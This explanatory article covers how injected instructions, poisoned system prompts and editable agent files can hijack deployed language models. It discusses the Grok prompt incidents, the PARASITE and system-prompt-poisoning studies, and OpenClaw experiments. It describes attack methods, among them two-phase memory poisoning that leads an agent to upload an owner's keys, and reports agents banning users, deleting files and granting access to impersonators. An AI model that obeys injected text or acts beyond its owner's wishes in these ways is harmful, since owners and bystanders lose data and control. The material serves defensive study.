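# Can injected manifestos or system instructions hijack a deployed language model, and how is this tested?

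## How a deployed model receives its instructions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic develop these models, and other businesses build products on them, from customer-service chatbots to coding tools. The business behind a product is called the operator, and the person who types into it is the user. Many products are now agents, in which the model can also take actions such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. Operators write instructions for the model in ordinary language and seldom alter the model itself. Software gives the model these instructions along with everything else it has to read.

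A deployed model receives instructions as text, which makes it easy to adapt but also gives anyone who can get text in front of it some chance of steering it. That text may be one sentence hidden in a web page, or a long document that gives the model a new name, values and rules. Whether it can take control depends on what the model reads and how well the model can tell one writer from another.

### What the model reads, in order

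A model's context window is the text it reads at once, which software reassembles for every reply. In *Explaining prompt injection*, Rijo (2026) lists its parts as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, definitions of the tools the model may call, and the output of each call, which the software appends as more text.

The system prompt is the text an operator places before every conversation to tell the model its role and rules. A shop's system prompt might name the assistant, set out the returns policy and forbid talk of competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the core prompt of its consumer apps, but the model also reads other text. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which the published text no longer mentioned.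 The model described the tool's rules and attributed them to a series of blocks that follow the core prompt and vary with the features in use, such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own context is weak evidence alone, but this one is credible because longer prompts that outsiders have extracted contain the same kinds of block.

A deployed model can also receive instructions from instruction documents, which are files that software loads for the model to follow. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main ones are named CLAUDE.md and hold build commands, conventions and standing rules. An organisation, a user and a project can each have one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads these files when a session starts and delivers them as a user message straight after the system prompt. The broadest file loads first, so a project's instructions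 appear after the user's own. Files in subfolders load later, when the model reads something in that folder. If somebody edits a file during a session, the change, including any injected instruction, normally takes effect in the next session.

The conversation follows, with the user's messages and the model's replies in turn and tool results added as they arrive. When an agent opens a web page or an email, the software copies the text into the context window, after the user's request and just before the model's next step. On a long task, an agent may read far more text from its tools than from its user, and strangers may have written most of the tool text.

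### One sequence of tokens

Software joins all of these items into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. In *Inside the Prompt*, the security researcher Yeung (2026) follows a three-message conversation through this process: a system message that sets up a helpful chatbot, a user's question about why the sky is blue, and the answer. The software first converts the text of each message into ordinary tokens. It then joins the messages and adds special tokens that mark where each begins and ends, with a label for its role: system, user or assistant. The special tokens have numbers outside the ordinary vocabulary. Because the software converts a user's text before adding them, a user who types something that looks like a marker gets only ordinary tokens.

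The software can guarantee where a marker appears but not how the model responds to it, because the model learns that from examples. After its first round of training, a model only continues text. When Yeung gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 a plain greeting, it continued the text instead of replying. Developers then train the model on many conversations in the marked format until it answers as an assistant would. Further training teaches it the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of sources that determines which instruction to follow when two conflict. No stage of training adds a mechanism that stops the model from acting on words in the wrong section. Yeung also found that imitation markers made of ordinary characters can make a model give more weight to the text after them.

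*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how far the learned markers govern what happens inside a model. The researchers built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity at each token to estimate which role the model has assigned to it. To train the probe, they wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning passages scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in markers for user text, the same passages still scored 85%, because the style of the writing had decided the role.

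Ye and colleagues repeated the test on text that sounds like a user but arrives from a tool, the case that matters most for agents. Across four models and 200 real conversations, such text still scored between 76% and 88% as user text, and never above 20% as tool output. They also made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to send out a secret file while it summarised a web page, keeping the command fixed and varying only the wording around it. The agent complied 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest.

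These results come from models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and nobody has published the same measurement for the largest commercial systems. In another of the paper's experiments, a plain injected command succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to the models recognising attack patterns they saw in training, which helps little against unfamiliar patterns.

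Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its page on that model's system prompt, includes a warning to the model that users can add tagged text claiming to come from Anthropic, which it should treat with caution. The model receives this warning in the same sequence as the text it warns about.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text from someone without authority that the model obeys as an instruction. In direct injection, the user types it. Yeung gives the example of an operator who forbids all questions about a certain bank, and a user who gets an answer by telling the model to respond anyway. In indirect injection, the text is in something the system reads, such as a web page, email or file. For example, a recruiter might ask a model to score job applications, and one applicant's CV might contain a hidden line ordering the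 model to approve it. If the model obeys, the recruiter sees nothing odd. An injection has hijacked a model when the model follows the injected text against the wishes of its operator or user.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often use the two words interchangeably. A jailbreaker is a user who wants content that the developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a jailbreak as a harmful request disguised as a harmless one, while a prompt injection is ordinary input disguised as an instruction from the system. The two overlap when a user poses as the operator to get forbidden content, and Ye and colleagues count only such jailbreaks as prompt injection.

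The distinction affects which defences help. In June 2026 a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that a true jailbreak would have to yield meaningful help with something like a bioweapon, and that separate classifiers outside the model guard against that. Classifiers of this kind look for dangerous content, and a hijacked recruiting assistant's favourable report on a job applicant contains none.

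### How the problem got its name

In the first known warning, the company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 under the name "command injection", according to Rijo. That September the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to be translated contained an instruction to do so. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name now in use, "prompt injection". In November Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published the first systematic figures in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, after attacking 35 application prompts from OpenAI's examples page. They measured goal hijacking, which makes the model print a text of the attacker's choice, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its system prompt. Their best attacks succeeded 58.6% of the time for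 hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. Small changes of wording affected the results greatly (the leaking rate started at 2.9%), and the most capable GPT-3 version was the easiest to hijack. These findings are for a 2022 model, for which developers joined their instructions and the user's text into one string.

In these early cases the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in content the model reads, which they called indirect prompt injection. Their main target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on that page, in text invisible to the user, changed the model's behaviour. The researchers listed other ways in: email that an assistant processes automatically, code that a programming tool imports,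 and text that a user copies from an attacker's site and pastes into a chat. They also foresaw an injection that copies itself into a model's memory and persists into later sessions. They gave demonstrations but no success rates. The paper still shaped most later work, because the victim no longer had to do anything unusual.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the language SQL to query databases. The attacker types a fragment of SQL into a form, for instance in the username box, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs the attacker's command. Developers made the same mistake when they built products on GPT-3 that pasted strangers' text into trusted prompts.

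Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection because the program sends the command and the user's entry separately, and the database never interprets the entry as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would similarly separate instructions from input. However, one version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, and it still followed instructions placed in the input. Within days, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In an April 2023 update to his original post, he called the separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with current model designs.

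SQL injection helps explain how prompt injection gets in but not how to stop it, because a language model processes instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens. A database engine executes commands and stores data as separate operations, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The post prefers to compare it to the confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises operators to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and to give up any use whose remaining risk they cannot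 tolerate.

### How long instruction documents have become

The prompts in the 2022 tests were often a line or two. Published system prompts now run to many pages, and the full text a model receives is longer still. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June 2026, has about 22,000 characters. The same week, Pliny released what SecurityWeek called an alleged internal version. In *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) put that version at about 120,000 characters. In September, the portal reported in *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) that about 275,000 characters had been extracted for Fable 5.1, compared with about 27,000 published.

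The text extracted from Fable 5.2 in November was 953,659 characters long, compared with 31,881 in Anthropic's published version. About 196,000 of those characters were rules on behaviour, memory and safety. Another 330,000 defined 128 tools, and 428,000 were in 44 skill files, which are packaged instructions for particular kinds of task. One tool's definition was 37,794 characters long, more than the whole published prompt. At roughly four characters per token, the full text would fill about a quarter of the model's one-million-token context window, but the blocks vary with the features in use and few conversations are likely to need them all.

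Not all system prompts are getting longer. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, the Anthropic engineer Tariq Shihipar explains that the newest models work better with fewer rules and examples. Long prompts are less secure. Earlier researchers had noticed that system prompts lose priority as they grow, and probes by Ye and colleagues offer an explanation. The further a token is from the start, the less the model registers it as system text, and adding system markers along the way made no difference. Long prompts are also hard to check. The Fable 5.2 text has 7,832 lines, and a reviewer could easily miss one that did not belong.

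### Manifestos and their three routes

Here, a manifesto is an instruction document that tells a model what it is, what it values and which rules it must follow. Legitimate prompts can take this form too, such as Anthropic's own, which tells Claude which model it is, how to treat people and what to refuse. When an attacker's manifesto looks like a legitimate prompt, a model that judges a text's source partly by its style has less to go on.

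A manifesto or set of instructions can reach a model by three routes. One is the system prompt, where it has the highest priority and applies to every conversation. Chang, Dai and colleagues (2025) showed this on a small scale in *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*, using a custom version of ChatGPT that gave advice on shoes and had hidden instructions favouring an invented brand. The assistant gave an ordinary answer when asked what it could do, but recommended the invented brand when asked to compare it with Nike. The operators wrote those instructions, so the victims were the users.

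Someone can also write a manifesto into a file that an agent reloads, such as a project's CLAUDE.md or the agent's memory notes. The software then includes the text in each new session and presents it as something the model should follow.

A manifesto can also reach the model as ordinary content, in a web page, a shared document or a message that a user pastes in. Such content has the least formal authority and normally lasts only as long as the conversation. Chang and colleagues also tested this route, by placing rules about the invented shoes on a professor's home page. When they asked ChatGPT about the professor with web search on, its reply included praise for the shoes, and the bias carried over into the answer to a later question in the same session. Each of their cases is a single demonstration on a model from early 2025, so they show that the route existed but not how often it worked.

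### Counting successes

Testers measure how often an attack works by its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. But attackers can try again, and Perez and Ribeiro pointed out in 2022 that a model's output varies from one run to the next, so a persistent attacker needs only one success. The k-attempt success rate accounts for this by measuring the share of attack scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

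If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, one attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. It follows that

k-attempt success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an email assistant obeys planted instructions 5% of the time, an attacker who sends it 20 emails containing them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100 emails, the probability is above 99%.

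Real attempts are seldom independent in this way. Suppose the 5% is an average over two equal groups of scenarios, one in which the assistant obeys a tenth of the time and one in which it never does. Twenty attempts would then succeed in about 88% of the scenarios in the first group, or 44% overall, compared with 64% if the attempts were independent. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the next email pushes the figure back up. A single-attempt rate is therefore only a rough guide to the success rate over twenty attempts, and a tester who needs that rate has to run all twenty.

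## Altered system prompts: Grok and the poisoning experiments

Someone who can edit the system prompt does not need repeated attempts, unlike an outsider whose planted instructions work 5% of the time. The best-known public cases of an altered system prompt involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly to users who tag it on X, Musk's social network, so anyone can notice when its behaviour changes.

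### Grok in May 2025

For a few hours beginning on 14 May 2025, Grok added claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies on other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reported that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reported that when another user asked how often the television network HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then began discussing "white genocide".

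xAI explained the next day that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time someone had made an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already reviewed prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got round the review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI blamed an employee without giving a name, and it did not disclose what the change was. Grok itself described an instruction to accept the genocide story as real and to work it into unrelated answers. That fits what users saw, though a model can invent such an account.

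xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change, according to IT-Online. It would add checks to stop employees from altering the prompt without review. It would also monitor Grok constantly, to respond faster when its automated systems missed a problem, as the DeepLearning.AI article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reported.

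xAI had given a similar explanation in February. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, X users found that a prompt update stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff.

### Grok in July 2025

The July episode followed a deliberate change by xAI. By 6 July the company had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, described a new instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

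In its apology, xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had restored instructions the company had retired at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These instructions changed how Grok interpreted X users' posts and left it susceptible to them, including extremist ones. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and promised to publish the new prompt.

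xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, in the statement that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reprinted. Musk's own posts fit this poorly. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July, in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quoted, he said that he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem, because too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model. Both accounts may be partly right, since a prompt can only bring out what a model has already learned.

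The episode also exposed a gap in one of the controls from May. The retired instructions included a line encouraging Grok to speak bluntly and not worry about offending politically correct people, but Willison did not find it in the history of the published prompts. He concluded that xAI's manual publishing process was inadequate and recommended that the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

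The output Grok had produced stayed on the web after xAI removed the instructions. Grok 4, which xAI released days later, has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) recorded that xAI then adjusted the prompt again and added a line requiring independent analysis.

### Why one edit reaches every user

An altered system prompt affects every conversation with the assistant, while an injected user message normally affects only the conversation where the attacker typed it. Starting a new conversation doesn't remove the altered prompt, because each one loads it again.

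*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) studies this kind of attack. The attacker can read and rewrite the system prompt and send a few prepared messages at the start, but cannot see or control what later users type, and the model itself is unchanged. The attacker might get in through a flaw in the application or in a third-party library it uses, intercept traffic between the developer and the model, or distribute an application with the poisoned prompt already inside. Guo and Cai do not include an employee with access to the prompt among these routes, which was xAI's explanation for the May incident.

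Their formal definition compares the original prompt s_t with a poisoned one s_p. If f(s, x) is the model's response to user input x under prompt s, then s_p is a poisoning when there is a non-empty set X of inputs such that

f(s_p, x) ≠ f(s_t, x) for every x in X

An edit meets this definition if it changes even one answer, including when the change is an improvement the operator wanted. The definition applies whether or not anyone had the right to make the edit.

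Guo and Cai describe four strategies, which they illustrate mostly with a program that scores how positive a sentence is:

- **Direct commands.** The attacker adds an instruction that shifts every result, for example by lowering all the scores.
- **Wrong examples.** Many system prompts include worked examples for the model to imitate. If the attacker gives a cheerful sentence about the weather a low score, the model will tend to mark down later sentences about the weather.
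- **Wrong examples in a continuing session.** The attacker also sends a few messages that tie the bad examples to new subjects. After messages about chocolate on a Friday and a picnic in the sun, a harmless sentence about chocolate at a picnic gets a low score too. This requires the victim to share a session with the attacker.
- **Faulty reasoning.** The examples reach correct conclusions by a bad method. One shows that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7, treating the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. By the same method, 7.18 is greater than 7.8.

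Guo and Cai tested such attacks on generative models and on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The tasks covered mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and language processing. The attacks notably reduced accuracy without a jailbreak. They still worked when the user's message used chain-of-thought prompting to get the model to reason step by step. They also reduced the benefit of retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model to consult.

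A model follows its system prompt because developers train it to. A wrong example or a flawed piece of reasoning is difficult for a defender to spot because it contains no suspicious command. A reviewer would approve the decimal examples if they checked only the conclusions.

### Prompts that misbehave only on chosen questions

The employee's edit in May was easy to notice because it made Grok bring up South Africa in a reply about baseball. A more careful attacker would leave ordinary answers alone. *PARASITE* (Pham and Le, 2025) showed that an attacker can do this with a system prompt published on a marketplace such as FlowGPT, where people download ready-made prompts. The victim might install a "history tutor" that teaches history well but gives a false answer to one question the attacker cares about. Third-party skill files raise the same problem, because users have to trust whoever wrote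 them.

The attacker needs only ordinary paid access to the model. An automated search first rewrites a prompt many times, keeping versions that change the answer to the target question but not the answers to other questions. It then makes small changes to single words, including typos, and keeps those that help. Pham and Le put the cost at about $2 per target.

For the main experiment, the researchers chose trivia questions that each model could already answer. They tuned each attack on 10 phrasings of the target question and 20 ordinary questions, then tested it on 100 new phrasings and 1,000 new ordinary questions. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. A successful attack lowers the score on target questions without changing the score on ordinary questions.

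| Model | Target questions, handwritten prompt | Target questions, poisoned prompt | Ordinary questions, handwritten prompt | Ordinary questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |
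| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |

The attack worked best on GPT-4o mini, whose score on the target questions nearly halved while its score on ordinary questions was slightly higher than with the handwritten prompt. The attack was easier to notice on the four open models, which lost 6 to 18 points on ordinary questions. Pham and Le found that tuning on more ordinary questions did not recover the loss, and they suggest that changing a model's answer about one thing also shifts its answers about related things. However, larger Qwen2.5 models kept more of their ordinary accuracy than smaller ones, so the attack may be harder to notice on better models.

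In a second experiment, Pham and Le tried to make models give a particular false answer to questions on subjects such as politics, health and conspiracy theories. In open-ended replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 84 for matching the attacker's answer, and GPT-4o mini scored 52.5. They used only ten target questions for each model. The questions come from a benchmark built around common misconceptions, so the models might have given some of the false answers without any attack.

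Every model in the study is small or old by late-2026 standards, and every test was a single question and answer. Pham and Le did not test whether people would notice the poisoned prompts.

### Why ordinary quality checks miss it

A company that adopts a new prompt will usually try it on a sample of typical questions and look at the average score. If one user question in 10,000 concerns the attacker's target, a random sample of 500 questions has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.9999^500) of including at least one such question. Even then, one wrong answer lowers the average by 0.2 percentage points, too little to prompt an investigation.

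A drop in scores on ordinary questions, like the one in the open models, is easier to detect, but a buyer would have to run the same questions with a different prompt to see it. A buyer who tests only the downloaded prompt sees the Llama 2 13B assistant score 67 and has no reason to expect 85.

Reading the prompt doesn't help much either. Pham and Le tested their poisoned prompts with several automated checks, including a grammar check and OpenAI's GPT-5 as a judge, and each flagged fewer than 7% of them. By comparison, GPT-5 flagged about 81% of prompts from an older method that adds strings of gibberish. Typos are poor evidence of poisoning because many legitimate system prompts contain them.

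Rewriting the prompt also failed to stop the attacks. When GPT-4o mini corrected the errors in a prompt that made DeepSeek 7B choose false answers, the attack's score fell only from 58.9 to 55.8. Heavier paraphrasing left a similar attack on Qwen2.5 7B at 64.3 and roughly halved the model's score on ordinary open-ended questions.

The security company Promptfoo lists the attack in its database under the attack's earlier name, SPECTRE. In the entry, *Conditional Prompt Hijack* (2025), Promptfoo advises companies to test prompts on high-risk questions, such as controversial political or medical ones, because standard benchmarks are insufficient. Testers who do not know the attacker's exact question still have a good chance of triggering the false answer if they ask about the right subject, because Pham and Le's prompts worked on phrasings that the search had never used.

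### Controls on changes to a prompt

The methods software teams use to control changes to code also suit prompts. A version history records each text that went live, with its author and date. In May, xAI could have used one to see what had changed and which version to restore, but only after the bot had started posting. In July, a history of the prompt file alone would have missed the cause, because the retired instructions came in through other code. A useful history therefore records the complete text the software sends to the model.

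Review by a second person would have stopped the May edit if the live system had refused any prompt without a recorded approval. xAI had a review process, but one employee could bypass it. In July, a reviewer might have seen only a routine code update unless they compared the full prompt before and after the update, with the retired lines shown as additions.

Signing a prompt can enforce approval. After the review, a release system uses a secret key to compute a signature from the exact text, and the chatbot's software checks the signature before loading the prompt. If anyone alters a character, the check fails. This would have blocked a direct edit to the live prompt in May unless the employee could also use the key. It would have caught the July instructions only if the software checked the final assembled text and xAI had not routinely signed the faulty release. A signature on a marketplace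 prompt shows who published it and that nobody has changed it since, which doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Signing is also hard to use with agents that are allowed to edit their own rule files, since each edit invalidates the signature.

Tests on sensitive topics can catch problems that a reader misses. The team keeps a fixed set of questions, runs them before each release and compares the answers with those from the last approved version. In May, even questions about baseball or television would have revealed the problem if someone had checked for irrelevant additions as well as wrong facts. In July, the retired instructions changed how Grok read other people's posts, so questions on their own might have produced normal answers. Testers would have had to place Grok in conversations that already contained extremist posts.

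The New York Times ran such a comparison from outside the company. Through Grok's programming interface, its reporters applied system prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asked 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July instruction to be politically incorrect, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version that runs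 without these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompt caused the slant.

This method can detect a shift but not show whether anyone approved it, so a team also needs the change records. The method needs a complete set of prompts, and the published set lacked the line that xAI blamed for the July fault. Monitoring after release is a last resort. xAI promised constant monitoring in May, but the July fault still ran for 16 hours, longer than the fault that prompted the promise.

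### Is an insider's edit prompt injection?

There is a good case that the May change was prompt injection. Grok obeyed text from an employee who had access to the prompt but no authority to make the change, and by xAI's account the result went against the operator's wishes. If an outsider had stolen the employee's password and made the same edit, Grok would have behaved the same way, and most people would call it an attack on the system prompt.

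The case against calling the Grok incident prompt injection is that Grok received the employee's words as its system prompt and followed them as it was trained to. A better instruction hierarchy would have made it follow them more reliably. In the attacks that Willison and Greshake and colleagues described, the model instead mistakes a stranger's words for its operator's. Guo and Cai also treat system prompt poisoning as distinct from prompt injection, because it persists across users, and Pham and Le describe their attack as a supply chain weakness.

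The second answer is more useful for planning defences, because access controls and review would have stopped the edit, whereas a more robust model would not. The first answer is still right about the harm, which was the same for users whatever the incident is called.

The July incident is harder to classify. xAI described a faulty update and no intruder, so the retired instructions were not an injection. But they let strangers' posts steer Grok, which is close to indirect injection even if nobody wrote the posts for that purpose. The deliberate edits of early July were not injections of either kind, since xAI had the right to make them. A user who relied on the company's promise of political neutrality could still object, as could a customer of the shoe assistant whose operators had told it to favour their own brand.

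## OpenClaw, an agent that can rewrite its own rules

Only xAI's staff and software could change Grok's prompt, and the company still lost control of it more than once. When an agent can edit its own instructions, anyone who can get it to make a change can alter them too. The best-studied agent of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the developer Peter Steinberger. It connects a language model of the owner's choice to the owner's chat apps, email, files and command line, and keeps running when nobody is talking to it. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal agent of early 2026, with more than 220,000 instances.

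### The files that define the agent

OpenClaw keeps an agent's persistent state, the files it reloads in later sessions, as plain text in a folder called the workspace. The main files are these:

| File | Contents |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions and safety rules |
| SOUL.md | Persona, values, boundaries and tone |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name and style |
| USER.md | A profile of the owner, with preferences |
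| MEMORY.md | Long-term notes |
| HEARTBEAT.md | A checklist for regular background checks |

According to the *System prompt* page of OpenClaw's documentation, the software adds these files to the system prompt on every turn, so the model does not have to open them. Words that an attacker gets into SOUL.md therefore reach the model as part of its highest-ranking text, whereas the same words in an email would reach it as ordinary content.

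Every 30 minutes by default, the software wakes the agent and prompts it to follow the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. A later page, OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, omits HEARTBEAT.md from its list of loaded files, so the details depend on the version.

SOUL.md is a manifesto by design. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has headings for core truths, boundaries and "vibe", and its rules include not leaking private things into shared spaces. It ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", just after an instruction to tell the user about any change. If an attacker rewrites the file, the owner may therefore be notified only if the model obeys an instruction in that same file.

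OpenClaw protects some technical settings more firmly. Its code stops the model from changing the settings that control command approval. But the documentation describes the safety text in the prompt as "advisory" and directs operators to tool policies, approvals and sandboxes (environments that limit what a program can reach) for enforcement. None of these controls can distinguish a good edit to SOUL.md from a bad one.

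By default, the software cuts off each file at 12,000 characters and all files combined at 60,000. At roughly four characters per token, an attacker can fit about 3,000 tokens, or several pages, in one file.

### A constitution that a stranger could edit

In early 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty AI researchers tried to break them (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). Each agent had its own virtual machine, unrestricted command-line access, an email account and access to a Discord chat server. Four of them, including one named Ash, ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the study calls anyone else a "non-owner".

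In the tenth case, a non-owner suggested that Ash help write a constitution for running the Discord server. They kept the text on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing short documents, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. The non-owner could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in particular ways.

On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash had to try to make other agents shut down, and it sent a manipulative email to an agent named Flux. Another holiday allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without asking permission. The researcher also added a table of banned members with invented reasons. When asked to enforce the bans, Ash removed people from the server, including members of the research team. Without being asked, Ash also shared the link to the document with other agents and explained the document to them.

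After Ash saved the link, the attacker never had to touch Ash's files again. Someone comparing the memory file from day to day would have seen only a single harmless line added. In Grok's July fault, the harmful text also came from outside the file that people were watching. To catch the constitution attack, a reviewer would have to track changes to every document that the agent's files link to.

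Shapira and colleagues think the holidays aroused less suspicion than plain rules would have. Ash had also co-written the document, which may have helped.

Another researcher in the study took over an agent's files more directly, by posing as its owner, Chris. Changing the display name to "Chris" failed in a channel where the agent had already seen the researcher's fixed account number. It worked in a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation. The researcher then got the agent to delete its persistent files, change its name and hand over administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed account number into the agent's instructions, although this helps only on platforms that provide one.

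### Fake authority that failed

The twelfth case shows how much the form of an attack matters. A researcher sent an agent a fake system update with instructions hidden in an encoded string, then a picture containing written commands. The researcher then tried made-up configuration commands and finally used tags to claim administrator rights. The agent refused them all, including more than 14 variations that combined such tags with role-play. It decoded the string, identified it as an attempt to steal data and dismissed the tags as "words in angle brackets".

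Developers have trained models to refuse many attacks like these, which fits Ye and colleagues' explanation for why plain injections now fail so often. A constitution written together over several conversations looks more like ordinary administration.

But the attacks also differed in what they asked for. In the twelfth case, the researcher wanted the agent to spread disinformation and explain how to hot-wire a car, and many models refuse such requests whoever makes them. Banning a member of a chat server, by contrast, is routine for a legitimate administrator. The study did not test the same request in both forms, so it can't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

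*Agents of Chaos* was an exploratory study. The constitution worked on one agent, and nobody repeated the attack under controlled conditions, so there is no success rate. Shapira and colleagues did not record every failed attempt, and several researchers had tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. A person was also steering Ash, reminding it to check the constitution and asking it to carry out the bans. The case shows that a stranger can control an agent through a document it has adopted, but not how often this would work or whether the control would continue without a person steering the agent.

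*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) matched a defence to each of the study's eleven successful attacks, based on nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. The defence against the constitution attack was to label outside text as untrusted and wrap trusted messages in structured metadata. This depends on the model respecting the labels, and the probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that a text's style can outweigh its markers.

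### Twelve harms on a working system

Wang and colleagues measured what Shapira and colleagues had only demonstrated. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to a working Gmail account, a local file system and the payment service Stripe in test mode. They defined 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger, refunding all recent charges or deleting the agent's workspace.

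Each attack had two phases. In the injection phase, a message led the agent to write false information into its own files. In the trigger phase, usually in a new session, an ordinary-looking request could prompt the agent to act on that information. For example, an attacker might get the agent to record the attacker's web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asks the agent to back up its settings, the agent uploads the owner's access keys to that address.

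Wang and colleagues tested each model on 88 cases: 12 with nothing poisoned, 24 with false memories, 26 with altered identity files (SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md or AGENTS.md) and 26 with a malicious skill. They ran every case five times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first. They checked the result from outside, for instance by confirming that an email had arrived. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

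| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing poisoned | 10.0 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Identity files poisoned | 33.1 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
| Memory poisoned | 44.2 | 80.8 | 83.3 | 89.2 |
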